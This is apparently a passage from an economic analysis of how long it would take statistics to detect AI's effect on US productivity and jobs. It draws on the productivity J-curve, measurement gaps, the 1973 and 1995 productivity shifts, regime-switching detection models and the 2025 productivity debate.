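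Goldman Sachs has also forecast when the gains will arrive, and the gains it expects by 2034 are much smaller than its estimate of what AI could eventually add. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US Global Long Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the bank's economists expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points to US growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* describes the 2027 boost as a measurable impact. An economist can calculate a boost of 0.1 points in a model, but nobody could detect it in published data. If the whole boost showed up in productivity and grew steadily, even a test designed for that path would have about a 9 percent chance of detecting it by the end of 2034.

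### The productivity J-curve

All these calculations assume that measured productivity rises as soon as AI starts to help. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why it may fall first when firms adopt a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers. These technologies are useful in most industries, but they require firms to redesign processes, retrain staff and develop new products. This work is an investment that pays off over many years, but national accounts mostly treat it as a running cost, so they count the hours as input without counting what those hours produce as output.

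Suppose people in an economy work a total of 100 hours a year, and each hour spent on ordinary production makes one unit of output. To use AI well, firms have to spend 12 hours over four years on reorganisation. Each of those hours adds 0.3 units to output in every later year, and nothing else makes output grow.

| Year | Hours spent on reorganisation | Recorded output | Recorded growth (%) | Output including reorganisation | Actual growth (%) |
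|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | – | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 98.0 | −2.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 96.6 | −1.4 | 100.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 101.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 101.0 | 3.3 | 103.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 103.6 | 2.6 | 103.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 103.6 | 0.0 | 103.6 | 0.0 |

Since total hours never change, output and labour productivity grow at the same rate. In the first two years, people move from ordinary production to reorganisation, an investment that the statistics don't record, so recorded productivity falls even though nobody has become less productive. In year 3, recorded growth is correct because firms spend as much time on reorganisation as they did the year before, and only changes in unrecorded investment distort the growth rate. In years 4 and 5, people return to ordinary production while the earlier investment raises output, and recorded growth is about three times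 actual growth.

An analyst who tested for an effect after three years would find that measured productivity had fallen by 0.7 percent a year, when actual productivity had risen by 0.6 percent a year. Two years later, an analyst who looked only at the latest figures would see growth of nearly 3 percent a year and might expect it to continue, even though it was about to stop.

Measured total factor productivity has a further error. The gain in year 5 comes entirely from the 12 hours of past investment, which are a form of capital. Because the accounts leave this capital out of the inputs, they record the gain as an increase in efficiency.

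These errors can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock-market values to estimate how much unrecorded investment accompanied computers. After correcting for it, they found that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed.

The J-curve can explain a missing effect only if unrecorded investment is large enough. This investment has to rise by about 1 percent of GDP to hide a 1-point gain for one year. In a US economy of roughly 30 trillion dollars, that is around 300 billion dollars, slightly more than the 286 billion dollars of US private AI investment that Esposito and Zhang report for 2025. Hiding the same gain for a second year would take another increase of that size, so unrecorded investment could plausibly conceal a large gain for a few years but not for decades.

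Firms also go through the J-curve at different times, so the dip in the national average is shallower and longer than in any single firm. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have no extra output yet, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not adopted AI on a large scale. Perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well and have gained a lot. Brynjolfsson believes that the United States is now entering the rising part of the curve (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*), but his claim rests on disputed figures for 2025. He also co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

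### What the national accounts leave out

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, lists AI as a separate type of software and counts data as an asset. Countries are due to improve their accounts under the revision, but Coyle and Poquiz expect several gaps to remain.

Statistical agencies don't currently record which AI services firms buy. Surveys usually combine them with other software, and firms also get AI inside products such as search engines and Microsoft 365 without paying for it separately. This gap delays attributing aggregate productivity gains to AI more than it delays detecting them. If a law firm uses AI to handle more cases, its extra output enters GDP whether or not anyone has recorded the AI, but without that record it is hard to show that AI caused the increase.

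Quality improvements are harder to account for. To measure real output, agencies adjust spending for changes in price. If a subscription costs the same every year but the AI gets much better, the quality-adjusted price has fallen and real output has risen. An agency that can't measure the improvement will record no change. Suppose households spent 0.5 percent of GDP on AI services whose quality improved by 40 percent a year. Missing that improvement would lower measured GDP growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. When firms are the customers, the error largely cancels out in GDP, because agencies understate both the AI company's output and its customers' inputs.

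AI can make recorded investment fall. Software, designs and films that firms use for several years count as investment, and agencies value many of them by what they cost to make. If AI lets a firm produce an equally good design at almost no cost, the design's recorded value drops. Under the new standard, agencies will also value data by what they cost to produce, although better AI models can make the same data more valuable.

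As with the J-curve, a gap in the accounts distorts measured growth only when its size relative to GDP changes. If agencies missed 1 percent of GDP every year, growth rates would be almost unaffected. AI use is growing quickly, so unrecorded gains could be too, but nobody has shown that they are large enough to account for much of what the more optimistic forecasters expect.

### Why job losses may be recorded before new jobs

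Employment data have a similar timing problem. In Esposito and Zhang's model, existing firms can cut hours as soon as AI does a task more cheaply, but they take time to find customers for extra output. AI also makes it easier to start new projects in the model, but founders have to develop them before hiring many people. Both authors are affiliated with micro1, which supplies human experts to train AI models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. micro1 benefits if people believe AI creates new kinds of work, which is a reason to look closely at the model's assumptions.

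In the main experiment, AI's computing efficiency rises by 50 percent, and the effort needed to start a project falls by 25 percent. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours immediately fall by 4.6 percent, then recover after about three years as existing firms expand and new products reach the market. If the same gain is spread over seven years, roughly the pace of AI adoption so far, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent. They reach that low after nearly four years, and the recovery takes just under seven. The dip is smaller because expansion and new work offset most of the labor savings as they occur.

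The delay in expansion matters most. If existing firms could sell more immediately, even the sudden gain would cut hours by only 0.07 percent.

Recording new work late makes the losses look larger. A firm's payroll cuts appear quickly in the statistics, but new work often begins with founders, freelancers and contractors who are not on any payroll. Esposito and Zhang estimate that if new work enters the figures one to three years late on average, the gradual dip of 0.23 percent appears as a fall of 0.6 to 1 percent. The apparent recovery then comes after about 8 to 12 years instead of 7.

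The model shows only that this sequence is possible. The experiment uses assumed shock sizes, not estimates from data on AI. The long-run recovery also depends on how people respond to higher incomes. If they take more of the gain as leisure, paid hours are still about half a percent below their starting level after 15 years.

Evidence from the spread of computers supports the first half of the sequence, job losses at existing firms, better than the second, job gains at new ones. By 1982, existing firms had lost more employment in industries more exposed to automation, with a gap of 5 percentage points (standard error 1.8) for a standard difference in exposure. New firms in those industries appeared to make up much of the loss by 1998, but the estimated gain of 5.9 points has a standard error of 7.2.

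Current payroll data are also too imprecise to settle the question. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 US industries between late 2022 and early 2026. For the same standard difference in exposure to language models, existing workplaces lost an additional 1.1 percent of employment, with a standard error of 1.9. With that standard error, the true gap would have to be about 5.3 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that these data can't distinguish their gradual scenario from no effect, but they argue that the data rule out a sudden shock, because a drop of more than 4 percent in total hours would have been obvious.

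### From use to output

AI's effects can be detected earlier in series closer to its use, where the signal is larger. The signal can shrink quickly further from that use. In software development, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

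Writing code is only one step towards a release, and if the other steps take as long as before, much of the time saved does not lead to more software. The additional software may also be less useful than existing software. Or users may need time to find it, in which case downloads would rise later. The three results alone don't show which explanation is right.

Smaller effects take much longer to detect. If the two series were equally noisy, a 30 percent step in releases would take 36 times as long to detect as a 180 percent step in coding activity. The signal would be weaker still in software companies' revenue, and weaker again in GDP, and both also respond to interest rates, demand and many other factors.

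New businesses are another example. Two studies that Esposito and Zhang review estimate that generative AI raised the formation of new firms by 10 to 20 percent in the industries where it helps founders most. These studies count registrations, applications and start-ups. Jobs at newly opened workplaces come later, and Esposito and Zhang find no link between those jobs and exposure to AI.

Early in such a chain, the signal can be large enough to detect almost immediately. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Dmitry Kobak and co-authors counted words in more than 15 million abstracts published since 2010. They compared how often each word appeared with a projection from earlier years. After ChatGPT's release, "delves" and other words that language models use often became much more common. From the excess, the team estimated that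 authors had used language models on at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts in 2024, and on as many as 40 percent in some groups of papers.

This series has very little noise because it contains about a million abstracts a year. A word that normally appears in one abstract in ten thousand would appear about 100 times a year, give or take 10. One year of data would be enough to detect a 28 percent increase with 80 percent power. "Delves" became more than twenty times as common. Kobak's team published a first estimate of at least 10 percent in June 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out.

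The change in the vocabulary of abstracts was also easier to attribute to the spread of language models, because few other events would make researchers in unrelated fields suddenly prefer the same verbs and adjectives. The pandemic had changed the vocabulary too, but mainly by adding words for its subject matter, such as the name of the virus.

The number of abstracts written with AI doesn't show whether the research improved or took less time. The link between vocabulary and AI use can also change. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) that "delve" became less common in abstracts soon after people pointed it out as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024. An analyst who tracked only that word would have concluded that researchers were giving up AI, when they may just have edited their text or used newer models.

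Series close to use therefore show change quickly, but they are a poor guide to how much it matters. A survey of 5,000 workers could easily detect the rise in adoption from 33 to 45 percent described at the start of this section, because the increase is about twelve times its standard error. Under Acemoglu's assumptions about tasks, that rise would have added around 0.65 percent to US productivity over two years. Noise in the productivity series over two years is typically about 1.9 percent, three times as much. Estimating the productivity gain from adoption requires assumptions about how much of their work people use AI for and how much they gain from it, and a more precise adoption survey would not make those assumptions more certain.

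## Why the productivity shifts of 1973 and 1995 were recognised late

US history provides a check on the formulas' waiting times. Economists took years to recognise the productivity slowdown of around 1973 and the recovery of around 1995, even though each changed annual labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points. In 2023, Goldman Sachs' economists projected that AI would raise growth by the same amount.

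### How long economists took

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates of trend productivity growth that forecasters published at the time. In early 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, put the trend at 2.8 percent a year. It cut this to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. The Council's estimate therefore took three or four years after the 1973 slowdown to move about halfway to the new trend, and five or six to reach it.

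The 1995 shift took almost as long to recognise. In early 1997, more than a year into the acceleration, the Council and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) both still expected productivity to grow by 1.2 percent a year. The CBO raised its forecast to 1.8 percent in 1999 and 2.3 percent in 2000. The Council's forecast stayed at 1.3 percent until 1999, then rose to 2.0 percent.

These delays fit the step formula fairly well. Edge and colleagues note that the standard deviation of annual productivity growth is about as large as either shift. With that much noise and a known baseline, a test needs about four years of data for a 50 percent chance of detecting a shift and about eight for an 80 percent chance. Forecasters weren't running significance tests, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that noise alone could have caused most of the delay.

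Formal tests remained inconclusive for much longer. In 2004, with more than fifty years of data, Edge and colleagues tested for a single break in productivity growth outside farming and got a p-value of about 10 percent. Including farms lowered the p-value to about 1 percent. A test for one break is poorly suited to a series that slowed and then recovered, which may explain part of the weak result.

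Economists also had good reason to distrust the strong productivity figures of the late 1990s, because productivity usually rises in a boom. In 2000 the economist Robert Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration in productivity growth to the business cycle. According to Kahn and Rich, the view that faster growth would last became accepted only during the 2001 recession, when productivity growth stayed relatively strong. A boom driven by AI investment could create the same doubt today, and a recession might again resolve it.

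### Publication lags and revisions

Publication accounts for only a few months of the delay. US productivity figures for a quarter normally come out during the next one, so the data available in August run to the end of June. Disruptions can add a little more. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) came out three weeks late so that forecasters could see the GDP figures for the end of 2025. It also used interpolated values for October's unemployment rate and consumer prices because of a government shutdown.

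Data revisions caused more trouble. In *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007) trace the revisions to productivity growth for 1996. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported growth of 0.8 percent in February 1997, which showed no acceleration. A year later it revised the figure to 1.9 percent. Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked. New survey data had lowered the estimate of hours growth by 0.6 percentage points, and a higher estimate of output accounted for the remaining half point or so. By 2007, further changes to the source data and methods had raised the figure to 2.7 percent.

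One of those changes came in 1999, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count firms' software purchases as investment, which adds to GDP, instead of as a running cost. Edge and colleagues cite an official estimate that new methods raised annual GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points for 1987 to 1994, but by only 0.2 points for 1995 to 1998. The new methods therefore raised the estimated trend but did not create the acceleration, which they made slightly smaller.

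The figures for other years also changed a lot. The table uses the vintages that Edge and colleagues assembled, each containing the data available to economists at the end of January. These vintages predate the Bureau's February releases, so the figures for 1996 differ from those above.

| Year | First estimate of growth (%) | One year later (%) | In January 2004 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
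| 1995 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1996 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1997 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1998 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1999 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 2000 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The first estimates differed from the 2004 figures by an average of 0.8 percentage points, more than the half point a year that AI might plausibly add. But the errors went in both directions, so average growth over all seven years was similar, at 2.2 percent in the first estimates and 2.0 percent in the 2004 data. Revisions most affected judgements based on one or two recent years, which are the years that matter for spotting a new trend early.

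### A rule for learning about a trend

To find out whether forecasters had been unreasonably slow, Edge and colleagues compared them with a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate).

The rule comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts and that nobody can observe directly. The gain, λ, is the share of each surprise that goes into the estimated trend. It depends on φ, the variance of yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise:

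λ = (φ/2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1).

If the trend changes a lot and the noise is small, λ is close to 1 and the estimated trend depends almost entirely on the latest figure. Edge and colleagues set λ at 0.115 a year, based on an earlier study of GDP. This implies that the trend typically changes each year by about an eighth as much as the noise does.

With this gain, if the estimated trend is 1.3 percent and productivity grows by 2.9 percent in one year, the estimate rises only to about 1.5 percent. After a lasting change in growth, the estimate takes almost six years to close half the gap to the new rate and about 13 years to close 80 percent of it.

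The rule's estimates were nevertheless close to the professional forecasts. The table compares its estimates for the start of each year with those of the CBO and with the mean forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a poll of economists that the Philadelphia Fed now runs.

| Start of | CBO (%) | Survey mean (%) | Rule, data as published (%) | Rule, data as revised by 2004 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
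| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

With the data as published, the rule's estimates dipped in 1997 and 2002 and recovered afterwards, as the survey's did. The match is more convincing because Edge and colleagues had not tuned the gain to fit the survey, although a slightly lower gain of about 0.10 would have fitted best. Over the 1970s, the rule's estimate fell by 1.2 points and the Council's by 1.3.

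The last two columns help show how much of the delay was due to bad data. With the revised figures, the rule would have put trend growth at 1.7 percent in early 1997 instead of 1.0 percent. But its estimate would have risen by only 0.2 points between 1995 and 2000 and would not have reached 2 percent until 2001. Revisions explain why forecasts first dipped and then jumped in 2000, but not most of the delay, because a cautious forecaster would have responded slowly even to accurate data.

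That conclusion depends on the gain being about right. With a gain of 0.22, which another study had estimated, the rule would have learned about twice as fast, but it would also have overshot, raising its estimate of trend growth by 1.7 points between 1995 and 2004 while forecasters raised theirs by about 1 point. The correct value is hard to estimate from the data. In one of the studies that Edge and colleagues cite, the 90 percent interval for the gain includes zero, a value that would mean the trend never changes.

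John Williams, one of the three authors, now runs the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In a May 2026 speech, he called identifying structural change in real time "extraordinarily difficult" (Reuters, *Fed's Williams*, 2026). He said that after a permanent shift, the economy at first tends to behave as if the shift were temporary.

In Edge and colleagues' economic model, the effects of a permanent rise in productivity growth depend on how quickly people recognise it. If everyone recognises it immediately, long-term interest rates rise and employment and investment drop sharply, whereas if people learn gradually, employment and investment boom and interest rates rise slowly. With gradual learning, bond yields would be of little use as an early sign of an AI effect, because investors would face the same noisy data as everyone else.

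Adding share prices to a model of productivity did not help either. Kahn and Rich found that it made the model's estimates more volatile, even with hindsight. This is a reason for caution about the study in the opening section that inferred AI's productivity effect from stock returns.

### Kahn and Rich's two-state model

Kahn and Rich tried to detect shifts in productivity growth sooner by using more data. In standard growth theory, productivity (output per hour), real pay per hour, and consumer spending per hour worked share a long-run trend that reflects technical progress. They can move apart for a few years, but not indefinitely. If all three start growing faster, the trend is more likely to have changed than if only productivity does.

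Their model splits each series into three parts:

series = common trend + its share of the business cycle + its own noise.

A fourth series, hours worked with its long-run trend removed, helps to identify the business cycle. The common trend grows at either 2.9 or 1.3 percent a year and occasionally switches between the two rates. Nobody can observe which rate currently applies, so the model estimates the probability of each. Every quarter, it starts with the previous probabilities, allows for a small chance that the rate has just switched, and applies Bayes' rule to the new data. Kahn and Rich estimated both the growth rates and the switching dates from the data.

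A simplified example shows why the extra series help. Suppose the model gives the high-growth state a probability of 5 percent, and productivity then grows by exactly 2.9 percent every quarter. In *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003), the quarterly noise in US productivity growth since 1996 had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, close to the rough guess of 2.7 used in earlier sections. If we ignore further switches, each quarter multiplies the odds of high growth by about 1.22. The probability then takes nearly four years to reach 50 percent and more than seven to reach 95 percent. If the other two series were equally noisy and their noise were independent, those waits would fall to about 15 months and two and a half years.

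The noise in the different series is not fully independent, because an error in measured prices, for example, can distort several of them at once. But including data on pay and consumption made a large difference. When Kahn and Rich used only productivity and hours, the model's probability for the high-growth state was still about 50 percent in mid-2002, more than six years after growth had picked up.

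In 2006 Kahn and Rich tested the full model on the data as published each August from 1993 onwards, except in 1996. The long-run forecast had barely changed with the 1997 data. The probability of high growth rose distinctly with the 1998 data, and with the 1999 data the probabilities were almost the same as with hindsight. They concluded that the model would have given a preliminary sign within a year and a conclusive one within two.

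That lag is counted from 1997, the model's date for the shift. Jorgenson and colleagues place the break at the end of 1995, and the conclusive sign came over three and a half years after that. It came only about six months before professional forecasters sharply raised their own estimates. Kahn and Rich also designed the model after the acceleration, when they already knew that growth had slowed once and recovered once, so someone working in 1997 might not have thought to build it.

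### How two years became one quarter

Kahn and Rich had earlier published very different figures for the speed of detection. Their January 2003 staff report said the method would have detected the shift within two years, while their October 2003 draft of *Tracking the New Economy* said one quarter. Both versions used revised data rather than the figures available at the time, and both used parameters estimated from the full sample.

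The January version required a probability of 95 percent to identify an acceleration. Using later observations, it dated the acceleration to the first quarter of 1998. Using only the observations up to each quarter, it did not reach a probability above 95 percent until it had data to the end of 1999, seven quarters later.

The October version lowered the threshold to 50 percent. With hindsight, the probability first passed that level in the second quarter of 1998, but without hindsight it did so a quarter later, when it rose from 45 to 63 percent. The claimed lag of one quarter is the gap between these two crossings, not the time since growth changed. Because productivity tends to move about three quarters before consumption and hours, Kahn and Rich dated the acceleration itself to the third quarter of 1997. Detection at the 50 percent threshold therefore took four quarters, not counting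 any publication delay.

The lower threshold of 50 percent would also have produced three false alarms that the 95 percent threshold would have avoided. During the long period of slow growth, the estimated probability of high growth reached 72 percent in 1977, 82 percent in 1986 and 67 percent in 1992. With hindsight, all three figures drop to 10 percent or less. Kahn and Rich argue that a true real-time test would probably have given weaker false alarms, because their parameters already reflected the return of fast growth in the late 1990s.

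### The warning of 2005

In mid-2005 the model's estimated probability that productivity growth had slowed again began to rise, mainly because pay was growing slowly. About a year later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised pay growth upwards, and the probability fell below 5 percent. In their November 2006 article, Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm" and expected productivity growth of nearly 3 percent to continue.

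Jorgenson and colleagues were also optimistic. In February 2007, they projected productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year for the next decade and saw little evidence of a return to the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s.

Kahn and Rich (2011), in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, dated the slowdown to 2004 and put average productivity growth since then at 1.65 percent, down from 3.2 percent over the previous eight years. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, used a different approach and also found that growth had slowed before the recession, to roughly its 1973–1995 pace. Equitable Growth's *Productivity lost?* dates the slowdown in Fernald's analysis to around 2004.

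The 2005 warning was therefore correct, even though later revisions weakened the pay figures behind it. One revision removed the evidence for a slowdown, but the model's probability of low growth became high again less than a year later, between June and August 2007. Kahn and Rich attribute this mainly to another revision, which lowered productivity growth over the previous three years.

Even then, the evidence was inconclusive. Early figures showed productivity growing by more than 6 percent in 2009, and by June 2011 the probability of low growth was only about 40 percent. In August 2011, weak new data and further downward revisions raised it to about 90 percent. Detection took about three years or about seven, depending on which reading one accepts as final.

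The model's record looks better in a later test. *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, reports that the model detected the 1997 and 2005 shifts within about two years. For the second shift, the test uses the data available each August from 2005 to 2008. The probability of high growth is clearly lower in the August 2006 data and lower still a year later. Because the test uses data from only one point each year, it omits the November 2006 reading that led Kahn and Rich to dismiss the warning.

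The commentary also applies the model to recent data. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the last three quarters of 2023, but with the data available in August 2024, the model still indicated low growth. By November 2024, the model's probability of high growth had risen to 41 percent, mainly because a data revision raised estimated productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year, and growth in consumption and pay by even more.

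A revision of about a fifth of a point thus changed the result substantially. According to the commentary, AI is unlikely to have contributed much by then, because firms were only beginning to adopt it. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, from the San Francisco Fed, also applies a two-state model to recent data and describes the resulting probabilities as statistical assessments, not definitive predictions.

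### Three decades of professional forecasts

Since 1992, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists to predict productivity growth over the next ten years. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* compares the median forecasts with actual growth. From 1992 to 1998 the median forecast stayed at 1.5 percent, while growth over the decade after each forecast was between 2.1 and 2.7 percent. By 2004, just as the boom was ending, forecasters had raised the forecast to 2.5 percent, but growth over the next decade was about 1.3 percent.

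In both cases, the forecasts were closer to recent productivity growth than to the growth that followed. The data available at the time partly explain this. In early 1997, published figures showed average growth of only 0.7 percent over the previous ten years, so a forecast of 1.5 percent already assumed a marked improvement.

In February 2023, in the first survey after the launch of ChatGPT, forecasters lowered their median forecast to 1.3 percent. It had risen to 1.6 percent by early 2025 and 1.8 percent by early 2026. Kishor compares this to the 1990s, when forecasts stayed cautious as investment in new technology surged. He adds that enthusiasts for the "new economy" made their case years before the data supported it, and that some of their projections proved wrong.

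The latest increase in the forecast is faster than the learning rule would suggest. With a gain of 0.115, moving from 1.3 to 1.8 percent in three annual steps would require productivity growth of about 2.9 percent a year, well above the 2.1 percent average that Furman calculated for the period since the end of 2019. Forecasters may have raised their estimates partly because they expect AI to help, or because the 2024 revision improved the record for earlier years. The survey medians alone can't separate these explanations, so a rising forecast is weak evidence that productivity has already responded to AI.

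### Using three episodes to estimate the lag for AI

Official forecasters took roughly four years after 1973, and again after 1995, to make much of the needed adjustment to their productivity forecasts. For the mid-2000s slowdown, a model designed to detect such changes took about three years to give a strong signal and seven to give one that lasted. Even if these three lags are typical and the next is drawn from the same distribution, it has a one-in-four chance of being longer than all of them, and the data cannot show by how much.

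These cases are probably not typical. Economists know about them because the shifts were large and lasted for years. Smaller or briefer shifts may never have been identified, so the known examples understate how long an average shift takes to detect. Two of the three were slowdowns. Only the acceleration of the 1990s resembles what people expect from AI, and the length of its apparent lag depends largely on whether one counts from 1995 or 1997.

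The size of the change affects the delay more than any of these other factors. Under the step formula, if a change of 1.5 percentage points took four years to recognise, a change of 1 point would take about nine years and a change of half a point about 36. A change of 3 points would take one year. These figures assume that noise causes the whole delay and that growth changes suddenly, as it seems to have done in the past. AI adoption has been gradual so far, and the unrecorded investment behind the J-curve could lower measured growth at first.

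A model built around past shifts may also fail to detect a smaller one. With growth states of 1.3 and 2.9 percent and equal noise in both, productivity growth below the midpoint of 2.1 percent counts as evidence for the low state, however long it continues. If AI raised growth from 1.5 to 2 percent, the model would therefore assign a rising probability to growth still being in the low state. Adding a third state at 2.1 percent would allow for such an effect, but it would halve the gap between neighbouring states, so telling them apart would take about four times as much data.

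## Separating AI from other causes of US productivity growth

In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI was already raising US productivity. According to The Decoder, he put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade. He concluded that the economy was past the low point of the J-curve and that firms' earlier spending on reorganisation had begun to raise productivity.

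That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. US labour productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025.
2. This is well above the baseline, as estimated from past growth.
3. Neither the business cycle nor a change in who is working explains the excess.
4. AI does explain it.

If each of the four premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the conclusion has only a 41 percent chance.

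Brynjolfsson has a commercial interest through Workhelix, the AI consultancy he co-founded, and a long-standing bet with Robert Gordon that productivity will grow quickly this decade. These interests justify checking his premises but are not grounds for rejecting them. He acknowledged that productivity data are noisy and that confirming a trend takes several quarters.

### How fast productivity grew in 2025

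Brynjolfsson cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics revision that had just lowered the estimate of US job growth by about 403,000, and he put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7 percent.

The 3.7 percent figure for GDP growth was presumably a running estimate from before the official release. The first official estimate, published on 20 February, was 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown, according to an Economist article republished by Mint.

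The job figures are more reliable. The revision lowered the number of jobs employers added in 2025 by 403,000, from nearly 600,000 to about 180,000. That reduction is about a quarter of a percent of all US jobs, so if hours fell in proportion, the revision added about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth.

The January edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported productivity growth of 1.9 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025. In March, the Bureau (2026) reported that it had lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged. The September edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported growth of 2.6 percent for the same period, though for a slightly broader group of businesses that includes farms. The full effect of the revision was probably larger than this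 difference, because the Bureau also lowered hours for part of 2024.

Official full-year productivity growth for 2025 was still lower than Brynjolfsson's figure. The first estimate, published in March, was 2.2 percent, down from 3.0 percent in 2024, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. The next release lowered it to 2.1 percent, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

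These figures compare the average for 2025 with the average for 2024. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, growth was 2.5 percent. It would have been 2.7 or 2.8 percent in the March data, before the Bureau revised its estimate of fourth-quarter growth from an annual rate of 2.8 percent to 1.8 percent. If Brynjolfsson meant growth during the year, his claim was consistent with the first official figures but not with the revised ones.

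The Economist estimated from GDP and total hours worked that productivity grew by only 1.9 percent. Its estimate covers the whole economy, whereas the Bureau's headline series excludes government, non-profit institutions, households and farms.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline matters even more than the growth figure. Brynjolfsson used the past decade's average of 1.4 percent. The Bureau reports 1.5 percent a year for the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, and 2.1 percent since 1947. The table shows the excess in percentage points for each combination.

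| Growth in 2025 | Above 1.4% (past decade) | Above 1.5% (2007–2019) | Above 2.1% (since 1947) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (Brynjolfsson) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2.5% (official, during the year) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2.1% (official, annual average) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 1.9% (The Economist) | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

A low baseline is reasonable if the slow growth that began in the mid-2000s would have continued without AI. But growth has shifted before without AI, and the 2007–2019 cycle began with a financial crisis. The average since 1947 includes fast and slow periods, so it represents long-run growth better than a low baseline does, but it is a less reliable estimate of what growth would have been in 2025 without AI.

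Even the largest excess in the table, 1.3 points, is too small to count as a detection. If quarterly noise is 2.7 points (the rough guess from earlier sections), the average of four quarters has a standard error of 1.35 points. The excess is therefore about one standard error, and it would have to be about twice as large to be detectable.

Using more years doesn't help much. By November 2026, productivity growth since the end of 2019 had averaged 2.2 percent a year, 0.7 points more than in the previous cycle. If noise was the same in both cycles, the standard error of that gap is about 0.65 points, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time. The excess growth that some attribute to AI may therefore be noise. The competing explanations still matter because they imply different things about future growth.

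### Hiring, immigration and investment

One such explanation is that firms kept too many workers after the pandemic and have since let their headcount fall. Productivity then rises without any new technology because the remaining workers are busier. This is the main argument of *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

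CSIS compares the years up to 2025 with 2013–2019 and finds that growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year while output growth barely changed. In the 1995–2000 boom, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent a year to about 5 percent. After the recessions of 2001 and 2009, productivity rose because firms cut hours faster than output fell or recovered. CSIS considers the current episode more like 2009.

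CSIS overstates the similarity when it describes hours as falling. According to the Bureau's September figures, hours rose by 0.2 percent over the year to mid-2026 and by 0.4 percent a year since the end of 2019. CSIS acknowledges that a labour-saving technology would also slow the growth in hours. It replies that capital input has grown more slowly too, which would be odd if firms were investing heavily in such a technology. CSIS says this argument does not apply if unrecorded investment is very large, but proponents of the J-curve expect it to be very large.

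The hoarding explanation can be tested, because firms can release surplus workers only once and productivity growth should fall back when they have finished. CSIS estimates that if all of the labour-driven acceleration reversed, the US government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than official forecasts imply. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office added an assumption about AI to its productivity forecast for the first time.

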